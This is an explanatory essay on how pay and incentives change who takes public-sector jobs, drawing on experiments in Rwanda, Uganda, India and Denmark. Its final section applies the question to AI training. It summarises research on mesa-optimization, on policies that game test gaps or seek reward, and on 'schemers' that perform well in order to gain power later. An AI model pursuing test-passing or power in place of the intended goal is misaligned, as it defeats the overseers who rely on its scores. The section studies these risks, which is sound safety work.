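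An experiment could settle this by varying pay and information separately. As before, some groups would see the low pay figure and others the high one. Half the groups at each pay level would also learn exactly how much time promoters spend on health work. If high pay discouraged former volunteers only in the groups without this information, they must have been reacting to what they inferred about the job. If it discouraged them equally with and without the information, something else, such as competition or reputation, would have to explain it.

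Recruiting again in the same villages a few years later would be a cheaper test. By then, people would have seen what a promoter does, so they should infer little about the job from a high pay figure on a leaflet. Deserranno uses similar reasoning to explain why her results differ from those in Mexico and Zambia, where a well-known employer offered salaried posts with one kind of task. This explanation fits Zambia less well, because the post there was also new. An early paper on the Zambian experiment, *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, mentions that incentives might put off prosocial people by signalling something about the job. And since the Zambian estimate for applicants' prosociality was so imprecise, the two results may not differ much.

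### Animal health workers in Sierra Leone

In a study from Sierra Leone, changing how villages recruited community workers made little measurable difference. After the Ebola epidemic, the government began training villagers to treat sick animals and report disease. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, slides from October 2024 by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, describes a trial of this programme in Kono district between 2017 and 2019. The researchers varied whether a village meeting or the authorities chose the worker, whether villagers formally monitored the worker, and whether the worker received performance pay.

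The trial did not test whether pay attracts different people, because the workers had already finished training when they were assigned to incentives, as Voors and colleagues note in another set of slides. Performance pay could affect only how hard they worked. It raised an index of their performance by 0.06 from a base of about 0.50, with a standard error of 0.02, and monitoring by villagers raised it by 0.05.

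Letting the village choose raised the index by only 0.01, but the standard error was 0.03, so the true effect could be as large as that of performance pay. The treatment also had little chance to work, because the meeting and the authorities put forward different people in only 100 villages. Elsewhere they often named the same person, or one side named nobody.

If a village has only one plausible candidate, it doesn't matter who chooses. The Ugandan groups also had few candidates, with an average of 2.2 applicants when the leaflet advertised low pay. With so few, an advertisement that puts off one devoted woman may leave the recruiter with nobody like her to hire.

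## Rwanda: performance pay for teachers, randomized twice

In the Zambian and Ugandan experiments, recruits' reactions to what they learned after taking the job could be mistaken for an effect of selection. Leaver and colleagues reduced this problem in Rwanda by randomizing performance pay twice, before teachers applied and again after they had started work. Their experiment took place during hiring for the 2016 school year in six districts, which covered more than 600 posts and over 60 percent of the country's planned recruitment of teachers.

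These posts required a degree from a teacher training college, and people with that degree had other options. In a 2017 survey of recent graduates, 37 percent were teaching and 15 percent had other salaried jobs, which paid almost 30 percent more than teaching. Rwanda's government already paid many civil servants partly by performance, but teachers' bonuses were in practice the same for everyone, according to *Is A Pay-For-Performance Model For Teachers Effective In Improving Educational Outcomes?* (2022), a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, which managed the experiment.

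### Two contracts with the same average cost

Both contracts added a yearly bonus to the normal salary. Under the fixed wage, every teacher of grades 4 to 6 received 20,000 Rwandan francs (about $27). Under performance pay, the best fifth of these teachers in each district received 100,000 francs, about 15 percent of a year's salary, and the rest received no bonus. The average bonus was therefore the same under both contracts.

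A teacher who thought she had an average chance of winning had no financial reason to prefer either contract, unless she liked or disliked risk. A certain winner would gain 80,000 francs from performance pay, or 12 percent of her salary, and someone with no chance would lose 3 percent. Performance pay should therefore appeal to people who expect to teach well. But even a certain winner would gain less than half of what recent graduates could get by leaving teaching, so this is a fairly mild test of how performance pay changes who applies.

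Half of a teacher's score came from her pupils' learning. The other half gave equal weight to whether she was in school on the day of a surprise visit, whether she had planned her lessons, and how well she taught while observed.

Measuring learning fairly is difficult. If a bonus depends on average test scores, teachers in prosperous villages will usually win it, and if it depends on how many pupils pass, teachers have little reason to help those who are far from the pass mark. To avoid both problems, Leaver and colleagues adapted a method called pay for percentile, which the economists Barlevy and Neal proposed in 2012. In its basic form, it works like this:

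1. Test all pupils in the district at the start of the year and sort them into groups with similar scores.
2. Test them again at the end of the year, and rank each pupil only against those who started in the same group.
3. Average the ranks of each teacher's pupils.

The Rwandan version tested only a sample of pupils from each class, and mostly different pupils at the start and the end, so that teachers couldn't coach just the pupils whose scores would count. It placed the best pupil in the final sample in the same group as the best pupil in the first sample, the second-best in the same group as the first sample's second-best, and so on.

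In an example from the script for the teachers' briefing, a teacher's five sampled pupils belong to groups 1, 3, 6, 9 and 10, where group 1 is the strongest in the district. At the end of the year they rank 1st, 7th, 4th, 4th and 1st within their groups. Her total is 17, a good score because lower totals are better. The pupil in the weakest group helps her as much as the one in the strongest. A pupil who missed the test counted as having answered nothing correctly. In a second example, such a pupil ranks 40th and accounts for 40 of the teacher's 60 points. Teachers therefore had a strong reason to keep weak pupils in school.

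This complexity may not be necessary. *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) compared pay for percentile in Tanzania with a simpler scheme that rewarded teachers when pupils passed any of several proficiency thresholds. Both schemes raised test scores among pupils at every starting level, even though thresholds in theory encourage teachers to neglect some pupils.

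### Lots before and after hiring

Rwandan districts hire teachers separately for three families of subjects, so the six districts contained 18 labour markets. Leaver and colleagues drew lots to decide which contract to advertise in each. They advertised performance pay in seven markets and the fixed wage in seven. The other four got both contracts, because the researchers had drawn lots for individual subjects before they knew how districts grouped them. The analysis treats those four separately.

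People could learn about the contracts from leaflets, job fairs and a help desk in each district office. Advertisements on national radio also said that some new teachers in the six districts would be eligible for a programme that rewards the best performers. Listeners in the fixed-wage markets presumably heard these too, which may have blurred the difference between the two kinds of market. The help desks probably cleared up much of the confusion, since they had about 2,070 visitors, nearly as many as the 2,184 applications the districts received.

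Once the new teachers were in their classrooms, a second draw assigned performance pay to 85 of the 164 schools and the fixed wage to the other 79. It applied to every teacher of the upper grades, whatever she had applied for. This created four groups of recruits:

| | Applied for a fixed wage | Applied for performance pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Works on a fixed wage** | A | B |
| **Works on performance pay** | C | D |

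The selection effect is B − A or D − C, and the effort effect is C − A or D − B. D − A is the total effect of switching a country's teachers from one contract to the other.

Recruits in groups B and C did not get the contract they had applied for, so Leaver and colleagues promised all recruits another 80,000 francs if they stayed until the end of the school year. Someone who had counted on winning 100,000 francs but was placed in a fixed-wage school would still get 20,000 + 80,000 = 100,000. Someone who had expected a guaranteed 20,000 but was placed in a performance-pay school would get at least 80,000. Nobody refused the new contract.

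Money may not prevent disappointment, but the design also helps to remove the bias that disappointment would cause. Suppose the surprise makes recruits in B and C teach worse, lowering pupils' scores by k in both groups. Then B − A understates the selection effect by k and D − C overstates it by k, so their average is correct. The same is true of the effort effect. In Zambia, all the recruits who got late news about the career ladder had answered the same poster, so their reaction could not be cancelled out in this way. The cancellation in Rwanda is exact only if both surprises do equal harm, but this is a much weaker assumption than that they do no harm.

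### What the pupils learned

The table gives the main estimates in standard deviations of pupil learning, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The estimates come from about 155,000 test results in five subjects.

| | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection effect | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.16) | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.08) |
| Effort effect | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.15) | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.21) |

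The abstract of the published paper reports that in the second year the effort effect was 0.16 and the total rose to 0.20 "after allowing for selection". The difference of 0.04, a fifth of the total, is the estimated effect of selection, but its interval includes both a small loss and a gain as large as the effort effect. The test that Leaver and colleagues had preregistered as their main test of selection used both years together and gave an estimate of only 0.01.

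Some other versions of the estimate are higher and some are lower. A 2019 draft by Leaver and colleagues put the total effect at 0.21 and attributed a quarter of it to selection. In the final version, ordinary regression gives a second-year selection effect of 0.08 (p = 0.10), twice the figure from the method they had committed to. They chose that method using data from which someone else had removed the treatment labels, so they couldn't have picked it for its results. Performance pay probably didn't attract teachers who were noticeably worse at raising test scores, but there isn't much evidence that it attracted better ones.

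Leaver and colleagues also ran a regression that lets the effort effect differ between the two kinds of recruit, and its estimates can be used to calculate how each group did in the second year. Compared with pupils of group A, those of group B scored 0.03 higher, those of C 0.18 higher and those of D 0.17 higher. (These figures don't add up exactly to the main estimates because the regression is different.) So among teachers who worked on performance pay (groups C and D), the advertisement they had answered made almost no difference to their pupils' scores. For a government that plans to introduce performance pay permanently, this is the comparison that matters most.

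The Rwandan estimates show no sign that people who choose performance pay respond to it more strongly, as they did in the invented figures for the home-care agency. They also show no sign of disappointment among the recruits who were switched, which would look the same in the estimates. But the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect of either kind. In the final survey, the switched recruits reported fewer negative feelings than the others. This may be chance, since the survey covered several outcomes, or they may have been pleased with the extra 80,000 francs.

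The evidence for an effect on effort is stronger. During surprise visits, recruits on performance pay were 8 percentage points more likely to be in school than recruits on the fixed wage, who were there 89 percent of the time. Observers rated their teaching 0.10 points higher on a scale from 0 to 3, though the teachers may have tried harder while being watched. They were no more likely to have a lesson plan. The effect on learning is larger than the 0.03 another study found for performance pay in Minnesota, and a little smaller than the typical effect of schemes in poorer countries that reward only test scores.

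The reason both effects were larger in the second year is less clear. Leaver and colleagues suggest that new teachers need time to settle in, and say that the effect of performance pay on teachers already in the schools did not grow. But in their table, the estimated effect on those teachers rose from about 0.01 to 0.07. Both estimates are imprecise, and the rise was smaller than among recruits, but something else may have changed between the years, such as how well teachers understood the scheme.

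### Who applied and who was hired

Performance pay made no visible difference to applicants' final exam scores from teacher training college. The average score was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the confidence interval rules out a change of more than 0.02, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. However, recruits with higher exam scores were not better teachers, judged by how much their pupils' test results improved, and if anything the correlation was slightly negative. The applicant pool could therefore have become much better or worse at teaching without any change in these scores.

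To measure recruits' skills more directly, the researchers gave them five minutes to mark a pupil's exam paper in their main subject. Scores on this task weakly predicted pupils' progress (a rank correlation of 0.13). Recruits from the performance-pay markets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those from the fixed-wage markets. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.37), but the confidence interval runs from −0.84 to 0.27. Leaver and colleagues write in their introduction that they can rule out even small negative effects on measured skill, both among applicants and among new hires. This is right for the applicants' exam scores but not for the recruits' marking, where the data are compatible with even a large fall in skill.

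The clearest difference between the two groups of recruits was in how much they gave away. Each recruit received 2,000 francs (about $2.70) and could spend any part of it on supplies for pupils at her school. Every 200 francs bought a notebook and a pen for one child, chosen at random. Recruits who had applied for performance pay gave 10 percentage points less of the money than the others (p = 0.029, interval 2 to 16 points). This is a large gap, since recruits gave only about a quarter of the money on average. The two groups did not differ detectably in age, sex, attitude to risk or personality.

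Leaver and colleagues treat this as evidence that performance pay selected less motivated people. It probably did select less generous ones, but the timing of the game leaves some doubt. Recruits played it after they were hired but before the second draw, when those from the performance-pay markets still expected to compete for a bonus. That prospect may have made them less generous, or they may have held on to their cash because they couldn't be sure of a bonus. Donations in Uganda raised a similar problem, and the Rwandan data give weak evidence that such reactions occur. When recruits played the game again two years later, those who had worked on performance pay gave 4 points less than those on the fixed wage, after adjustment for what they had given the first time (p = 0.06). If real, this difference would be motivation crowding-out.

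### Less generous, but no worse at teaching

Even if the less generous recruits really were a different kind of person, the test scores show no sign that their pupils learned less, contrary to what critics of performance pay would expect.

The game may have measured the wrong thing. Someone may teach with great care because she enjoys it or takes pride in it, and still keep $2.70 that she needs. Across all the recruits, those who gave more were not better at raising test scores (the correlation was again slightly negative, at −0.08, p = 0.20). If generosity is unrelated to teaching, recruiting less generous teachers does no harm in the classroom.

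The recruits may also have been less motivated but more able, so that the two differences cancelled out. The model in Leaver and colleagues' appendix helps to tell these possibilities apart. A teacher with motivation τ and ability θ chooses her effort e. Effort costs her e², but she also gets τe of enjoyment from it, and it produces a performance of θe plus luck. On a fixed wage, her best choice is

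e = τ/2.

On performance pay, there is a prize B for reaching a certain level of performance. If luck is spread evenly over a range of width R, each extra unit of effort raises her chance of the prize by θ/R, and her best choice becomes

e = τ/2 + θB/(2R).

Only motivation gets teachers on a fixed wage to work, so a loss of motivation should be easiest to see in the fixed-wage schools. But group B's pupils did no worse in those schools than group A's. According to the model, group B must have been either about as motivated to teach as group A, whatever they did with the 2,000 francs, or more able.

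If they were more able, they should have outperformed the others in the performance-pay schools. Suppose one teacher has a motivation of 6 and an ability of 2, and another has a motivation of 4 and an ability of 3. On a fixed wage, their efforts are 3 and 2, and both achieve a performance of 6. With a prize of 40 and a range of luck of 10, as in the paper's numerical example, their efforts rise to 7 and 8, and their performances to 14 and 24. But in the Rwandan estimates, the selection effect was no larger in the performance-pay schools. This is some evidence that the game had little to do with motivation to teach, but it isn't decisive, because the estimates for the separate groups are imprecise and the model is very simple.

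More worryingly, caring about pupils may matter most for things that tests don't measure. Leaver and colleagues acknowledge that children taught by more self-regarding teachers might become more self-regarding themselves, and that teachers on performance pay might neglect whatever it doesn't reward. Test scores were their only measure of pupils, so they can't say whether either happened.

Evidence from Pakistan suggests that the second worry is realistic. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) reports a randomized trial in 230 schools that compared teachers without incentives to teachers with incentives based on their pupils' test scores and teachers with incentives based on their manager's evaluation. Both kinds of incentive raised test scores by similar amounts, but the kind based on test scores made other pupil outcomes worse, which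 the test scores alone would not have shown.

The Pakistani trial tested incentives on the job, so it is evidence about the effort effect and can't show whether less generous recruits harm their pupils. The Rwandan contract may also be safer than one based purely on tests, because half of the score came from attendance, planning and classroom practice. But the Pakistani result means that equal test scores are weak evidence of equal teaching. A follow-up in Rwanda could have compared how pupils treated each other in group A's classes and in group B's, since the two groups of teachers worked under the same contract and differed only in which advertisement they had answered.

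### Staying, leaving and larger stakes

Performance pay can also change a workforce through departures, as it did at Safelite. In Rwanda it had no such effect within the first year. About 80 percent of recruits were still in their schools at the start of the second year under either contract, and the estimated difference was zero (p = 0.94). Performance pay also did not detectably drive out the more skilled or more generous recruits, though with fewer than 250 recruits, only large differences could be detected.

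This was a weak test of retention. During the first year, every recruit had 80,000 francs to gain by staying. Leaver and colleagues also counted departures in February 2017, before the first awards were announced, so no teacher yet knew that she had missed out on one. Teachers' answers at the end of the second year are more informative, because by then they had been through a round of awards. Recruits on performance pay were still no more likely than the others to say that they expected to leave.

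Studies from the United States, which Leaver and colleagues summarize, suggest that performance pay sorts teachers by ability when it is a lasting part of the job. Washington, D.C. links teachers' pay to an evaluation that includes test scores. Dee and Wyckoff (2015) found that this made low-rated teachers more likely to quit, and later work found that better teachers replaced them. In Wisconsin, a reform allowed about half of the school districts to pay teachers more flexibly. Biasi (2019) found that teachers whose pupils made the most progress were more likely to move to those districts and less likely to leave teaching. The Wisconsin pay systems were not randomly assigned, so the better teachers may have moved partly for other reasons.

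Rwandan applicants had much less reason to sort themselves by pay scheme. The advertisements promised the bonus for only two years, and few people would choose or reject a career because of a two-year bonus. The applicants had also all finished their training before they heard of the scheme. Permanent performance pay might change who goes to teacher training college, and that could matter more than its effect on which graduates apply for a post.

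Innovations for Poverty Action reported in 2022 that the researchers were working with the government to extend the scheme. A national scheme would have a stronger effect on who becomes a teacher, but it would be harder to evaluate because every district would offer the same contract. If the government introduced it a few districts at a time, in random order, researchers could compare the young people who enrol in teacher training in the early and later districts, and measure their motives before they started teaching.

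## India and Denmark: whether public jobs attract dishonest applicants

Besides pay, prospects and a chance to help people, a public job may give an official opportunities to take bribes, pad her expenses or draw a salary for days she spends at home. If some people value these opportunities more than others do, the opportunities will affect who applies, just as a bonus would. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, point out that the experiments in Mexico and Zambia didn't directly address honesty. They found that Indian students who cheated in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. The journal version, published in 2017, has the same main conclusions. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite in Denmark.

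In Hanna and Wang's model, private employers pay f(A), which rises with a person's ability A, while the government pays everyone a fixed wage k. A government job is also worth g(P, C) to her, which rises with her taste for public service P and her propensity to cheat C. To get the job she must pass an exam, and preparing for it costs her e(A), which is lower for abler people. She takes the exam if

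k + g(P, C) − e(A) > f(A).

If we ignore the exam, someone who could earn a lot elsewhere applies only if she would gain a great deal from serving the public or from cheating it. Similar reasoning in the theory behind the Zambian experiment implied that the most able applicants would also be the most devoted, but here they may be the most corrupt.

In the example of the fifteen people who might work for the home-care agency, p now stands for what each would make by claiming for visits she never made. When the job pays 4, the ablest applicant could earn 8 elsewhere and would steal 4, as much as anyone, so an agency that hires her hires one of the worst thieves. Raising pay to 6 lowers applicants' average theft from 2.44 to 2.33, because the new applicants would steal less on average than the earlier ones.

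The exam can weaken the link between ability and corruption. Candidates in India may study for years. If extra ability reduces the burden of preparation by as much as it raises private-sector earnings, the most able applicants will be no more corrupt than the rest.

### Estimating lies that nobody can see

In 2012, Hanna and Wang recruited 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private, wrote down the results and earned half a rupee per point. A fair die averages 3.5, so an honest student should score about 147 points, and only about one in a hundred would reach 173. A student who reported 200 points almost certainly cheated, though nobody could tell on which rolls.

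Barfort and colleagues ran their version online in December 2014. They invited 3,000 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen and got 862 usable responses. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number from one to six, watched a die roll on the screen and then reported the number she had thought of. She earned 2 kroner (33 US cents) for each match.

To turn the number of matches into a measure of dishonesty, assume that a student cheats in some share θ of the rounds and always claims a match when she does. In the other rounds she matches one time in six, so her expected share of matches is θ + (1 − θ)/6. If she reports Y matches, solving for θ gives her estimated cheat rate:

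θ = (6/5) × (Y/40 − 1/6).

With 20 matches, the estimate is 0.4, which means she would have cheated in 16 rounds and matched honestly in 4 of the other 24. With only 5 matches, the estimate is −0.05, although a real cheat rate can't be negative. Barfort and colleagues keep negative estimates because rounding them up to zero would make honest groups look more dishonest than they are.

An honest student's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.07, so luck alone can easily put it anywhere between −0.14 and 0.14. The estimate is precise enough to tell a habitual cheat from an honest person, but not to identify someone who lied once or twice. Luck mostly averages out in comparisons between large groups.

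### Opposite results

| | India | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 669 | 862 |
| Most a student could earn from the dice | 126 rupees ($2.80) | 80 kroner ($13) |
| Students with totals in the top 1 percent of honest play | 34% | 60% |
| Students who wanted a public job | 43% | 42% |
| Students who cheated more were | more likely to want one | less likely to want one |

The Danish figure for wanting a public job is the share who ranked public administration among their top two of eight kinds of work.

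The Danish students cheated more than the Indian ones, although Denmark regularly ranks at or near the top internationally for low corruption. Barfort and colleagues attribute this to the game, because people in earlier studies lied more about a number in their head than about a die on the table. The difference in cheating rates is therefore weak evidence about which country's students are more honest, and the useful comparisons are between students in the same country.

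In India, a student whose dice total was one standard deviation (21 points) higher was 4.2 percentage points more likely to want a government job. The true link is probably somewhat stronger, because fair dice alone would produce over a quarter of the variation in the totals, and a predictor this noisy makes a relationship look weaker than it is. Barfort and colleagues avoided this problem by treating cheating as the outcome rather than the predictor.

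Hanna and Wang also gave each student 50 rupees to divide between herself and a charity, which received double what she gave. Students who kept more were more likely to want a government job, even among those who had cheated equally.

The link between cheating and job preference didn't differ detectably between more and less able students. Hanna and Wang conclude that choosing the most able candidates would neither worsen nor reduce corruption. This matters in India because the interview counts for only 13 percent of the score in the main national civil service exam, and the written papers for the rest. But the evidence is weak. Among less able students, those with above-median dice totals were 9.5 percentage points more likely to want a government job. The estimate for more able students was 7.7 points lower, with a standard error of 11.1, so the link among them could be stronger than among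 less able students, absent or reversed.

In Denmark, students who wanted to work in public administration cheated in an estimated 36 percent of rounds, compared with 46 percent for other students (the standard error of the gap is 2.7 points). The most honest students account for much of this gap. About 53 percent of those who almost never cheated wanted to work in public administration, compared with just under 40 percent of those who cheated a third of the time and about 35 percent of those who cheated more than half the time. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about public service motivation also cheated less.

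How much students cared about money seems to explain part of the Danish pattern. Students who gave all of a 15-kroner gift to charity cheated 24 points less than those who gave nothing, and students who named pay as one of the two most important features of a job cheated 8 points more than the rest. When Barfort and colleagues adjusted for these two measures, the gap in cheating between students who did and didn't want to work in public administration shrank by 30 percent. Ability and attitude to risk explained almost none of the gap. Finance, which pays these graduates by far the best, was the first choice of 19 percent of the more dishonest half of the students and 9 percent of the other half.

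### From the dice game to the workplace

A student who lies for a few rupees won't necessarily take bribes. To test whether cheating in the dice game predicts misconduct at work, Hanna and Wang had 165 government nurses in the state of Karnataka play it for sweets, since they couldn't pay officials in cash. Inspectors had made surprise visits to the nurses' health centres over more than two years for another study, and had found the nurses present only 49 percent of the time. Nurses with above-median dice totals were there 7.5 percentage points less often than the others. The nurses' totals were unrelated to the attendance of the doctors at the same centres, which is evidence against the explanation that badly run centres cause both absence and cheating.

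This is useful evidence, because few studies of honesty games have records of how people behave at work. But the standard error is 3.8 points, so the result only just passes the usual test of significance. The nurses also cheated much less than the students. Honest rolling alone would produce about two thirds of the variation in the nurses' totals, so many nurses above the median were probably just lucky. If the link is real, this luck makes it look much weaker than it is.

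The timing is also a problem, because the nurses played the game after most of the visits and after an average of more than eight years in government service. Those with longer service had slightly higher totals, so the job may have made some of them less honest, which would not be selection. The students hadn't yet started their careers, so they are better evidence about who is attracted to public work. Barfort and colleagues mention other research in which similar games predicted misbehaviour at school, but they had no records of misconduct by Danish officials.

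Students who want a public job also may not get one. Barfort and colleagues used official records to follow the 155 students who had graduated and found work by January 2017. Those who had ranked public administration in their top two were 48 percentage points more likely than the others to be working in it, so stated preferences did predict jobs. The graduates in public administration had cheated 8.5 points less than those in other jobs. This is close to the gap among all the students, but with a standard error of 6.7 points it could easily be due to chance. Hanna and Wang also collected contact details to follow their students, but their 2014 paper has no results on the students' later jobs.

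### Higher pay for Danish officials

Danish graduates in these subjects start on about 5,000 kroner ($830) a month less in the public sector than in the private sector. Barfort and colleagues asked the students to choose between their favourite public job and their favourite private job under nine different pay gaps. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner more, students who still chose the public one had cheated in 31 percent of rounds, versus 43 percent among those who chose the private one. At the actual pay gap, the difference was 9 percentage points. It shrank further as public pay rose, and once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more than the private one, the students who chose the public job were those who had cheated more.

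Delfgaauw and Dur's argument for low pay would predict this if honest people tend to care less about money. Low pay can work as a filter in Denmark because economists who join a ministry there usually give up a higher wage elsewhere, unlike most of the applicants in Mexico.

The effect is modest, however. Each 1,000 kroner added to public pay narrowed the difference in cheating by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, so matching private pay would narrow it by 2 or 3 points. The choices were also hypothetical, so students gave up no real money by turning down 5,000 kroner. Barfort and colleagues don't recommend pay cuts for officials in corrupt countries. Higher pay may make officials more afraid of losing their jobs, and some need it to get by without taking bribes.

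### Whether corruption sustains itself

The two results may help explain why some countries stay honest and others stay corrupt. Where officials rarely take bribes, a dishonest graduate can expect to make more money in a bank, so the government recruits mostly honest people and bribery stays rare. A government career appeals to her more if bribery is common, and her arrival then helps keep it common. Barfort and colleagues suggest that Denmark may benefit from a virtuous cycle. In a conference abstract for the same study, *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Olsen made the stronger claim that selection plays an important part in sustaining differences between countries.

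Neither study tested this cycle. Barfort and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't examine how the expected level of corruption affects job choices, because nothing in their survey varied it. They cite a survey experiment in Costa Rica by Corbacho and colleagues (2016) as evidence that corruption can reinforce itself, but that experiment was about whether people engage in corruption, while the cycle requires corruption to affect which careers people choose.

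Differences in legal pay could also explain the contrast between the two countries. Barfort and colleagues note that governments in many poorer countries with serious corruption pay considerably more than private employers, while the Danish government pays less. If people who cheat care more about money, they will prefer the public sector in those countries and the private sector in Denmark, even if they never expect to take a bribe. The Danish answers about pay support this explanation, since the difference in cheating reversed when the public job paid much more.

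If dishonest people want government jobs for the bribes, a higher salary should reduce their share of applicants by attracting more honest people, as it did in the home-care example. But raising the salary will attract more dishonest people if the salary is what they want. Hanna and Wang didn't ask their students about different salaries, so their results can't show which explanation is true in India.

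Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues, in *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, had 1,091 prospective public employees in ten countries play a similar guessing game and found more cheating in the more corrupt countries. The cycle would produce this pattern, but so would more cheating by everyone in those countries, whatever career they wanted. Detecting selection requires comparing people who want public jobs with people in the same country who don't.

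In a smaller study, Banerjee, Baul and Rosenblat (2015) found more dishonesty at an Indian university that prepares students for public careers than at another. In another smaller study, Alatas and colleagues (2009) found no link between job preferences and behaviour in a bribery game among 60 Indonesian students. That may be because the game was openly about corruption, which gave students a reason to hide their dishonesty.

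Even if the cycle exists, it probably explains only a small part of Denmark's low corruption. The students who wanted to work in public administration cheated in 36 percent of rounds, only 6 points below the average for all students. If a third of Danish officials' decisions were dishonest, Denmark would not rank among the least corrupt countries. Most officials presumably behave better at work than students do in an anonymous game, where nobody can be caught and a lie costs a stranger 33 cents.

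## Whether training selects motives as recruitment does

In the experiments so far, people already had their motives when the job was offered, and the incentive scheme changed which of them took it. AI developers train models rather than recruiting them this way. In the first stage, called pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text. Developers then often add reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

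Suppose a model is trained to write code, with automated tests as the grader. It could score well because its choices aim at working code, at passing the tests, or at gaining influence after training, if a good record helps with that. As long as the tests are sound, all three motives lead to working code, and training strengthens whichever one the model has. If the tests have gaps, a policy that aims at passing them will sometimes outscore one that aims at working code, and training may then shift the model towards the motive of passing the tests.

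### What the grader can't see

The question goes back at least to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what someone optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A designer shaped a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap doesn't pursue any goal. They are concerned with networks that do pursue one, by searching through possible plans for those that do best on an internal objective.

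Write θ for the network's parameters and π for a policy. Let O_base be the objective that training uses to score policies, and O_mesa the network's own objective. If the network always finds the best policy by its own objective, training looks for

θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Training selects the parameters whose policy scores best. The network's own objective affects this selection only through the behaviour it produces, so two objectives that produce the same behaviour in training score equally well.

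In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns the lamp on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A policy that aims at light and one that aims at button presses will both press the button as often as they can. Training scores only what the policies do, so it doesn't separate them, even though an observer could work out that the reward is for the light because it arrives ten seconds after the press.

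Another reason to expect substitutes for the intended goal is that they can be easier to pursue. A child who dislikes pain will try not to stub her toe, without needing to work out that doing so would slightly lower her chance of having children twenty years later.

Hubinger and colleagues go further and suggest that when training can't distinguish between many objectives, most of the policies that do well will have the wrong one, because only one of the many possible objectives is right. This argument is weaker because the number of possible objectives matters less than how easily training reaches each of them. Similarly, most people in a town may have no interest in home care, but knowing this doesn't help much in predicting who will apply to the agency. Hubinger and colleagues themselves stress that training moves in small steps, so it is likely to find a policy only if a path of fairly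 steady improvement leads there.

### Four motives behind the same score

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the possible motives. Carlsmith compares the problem to a job candidate who claims to be excited about widgets. His categories depend on the episode, the period over which training puts pressure on a policy's results. For a coding model, an episode might be a single task, from the instructions to the score. The table lists his four types, with counterparts from the home-care agency.

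| Carlsmith's term | What the policy aims at | A similar home-care assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | The goal that the reward process specifies | Wants her clients to be well looked after |
| Misgeneralized non-training-gamer | Something else that went along with reward in training | Enjoys a chat, which has always pleased her clients |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | The reward itself, within the current episode | Wants this month's bonus |
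| Schemer | Power later, with high reward as a means to it | Wants her clients' trust, and eventually their bank cards |

All four assistants may get excellent ratings for years, but the one who works for the bonus may start to skip visits if a client becomes too confused to rate them. Carlsmith acknowledges that a policy may mix several of these motives, as most employees do.

He worries most about schemers. His main argument is that if performing well in training is a useful way to gain power, a very wide range of long-term goals would give a policy reason to do so. Someone saving for a boat and someone saving for her daughter's school fees will both try to impress at an interview. A policy that performs well without scheming must have much more specific goals.

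Carlsmith also gives several reasons why training might work against schemers. A schemer has to reason about its long-term plans as well as the task, which may reduce its reward. Its goals may also change during training even if it performs well, which would remove one common reason for scheming. Before a policy has situational awareness, meaning it represents the fact that it is a model in training, a long-term goal gives it no reason to seek a high score. At this stage, training penalizes the goal whenever it leads the policy to give up reward. He therefore thinks it matters a great deal whether long-term goals or situational awareness develop first.

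He estimates about a 25 percent chance that a model will scheme if it is goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better than humans, and trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks. He admits that this is a gut estimate. His argument also assumes that the model pursues goals coherently, so the probability for any particular system could be much lower.

### Whether reward-seekers come from reward

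In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that an agent can earn reward without aiming at it. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. He also argues that reinforcement learning probably won't produce agents that care mainly about reward.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the network is recognizing rubbish, grasping it and finding the bin, so the update strengthens these processes. If nothing in the network related to the button, the update can't strengthen a tendency to aim at it, because no such tendency exists. The robot may later learn to predict what the button does. But by then its choices aim at putting rubbish away, and pressing its own button would train it to press buttons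 instead.

Turner also disputes the claim that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people don't generally aim to spread theirs. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things as for getting reward.

In recruitment terms, this argument is about the applicant pool. Just as Zambia's health ministry couldn't have attracted stronger candidates merely by demanding higher exam scores, training can't directly strengthen a motive that never influences what the policy does. The comparison is loose because, as Turner acknowledges, reward also creates new ways of thinking.

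In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the post's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earns, without a learned model of its surroundings. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a later forum discussion, includes the objection that the argument fails even for these methods because of meta-learning, in which training produces a policy that itself contains a learning procedure. For example, a policy that has to play one unfamiliar game after another, and sees its score as it plays, can do well by learning from the score what each game requires, and it would then be following the score in every game.

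A more serious limit is that Turner did not try to analyze reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers now make most of their leading systems. Pretraining text includes many descriptions of exams, examiners and cheating, so such a model may be able to reason about its grader from the start of reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that several leading models reason this way during training without special prompting.

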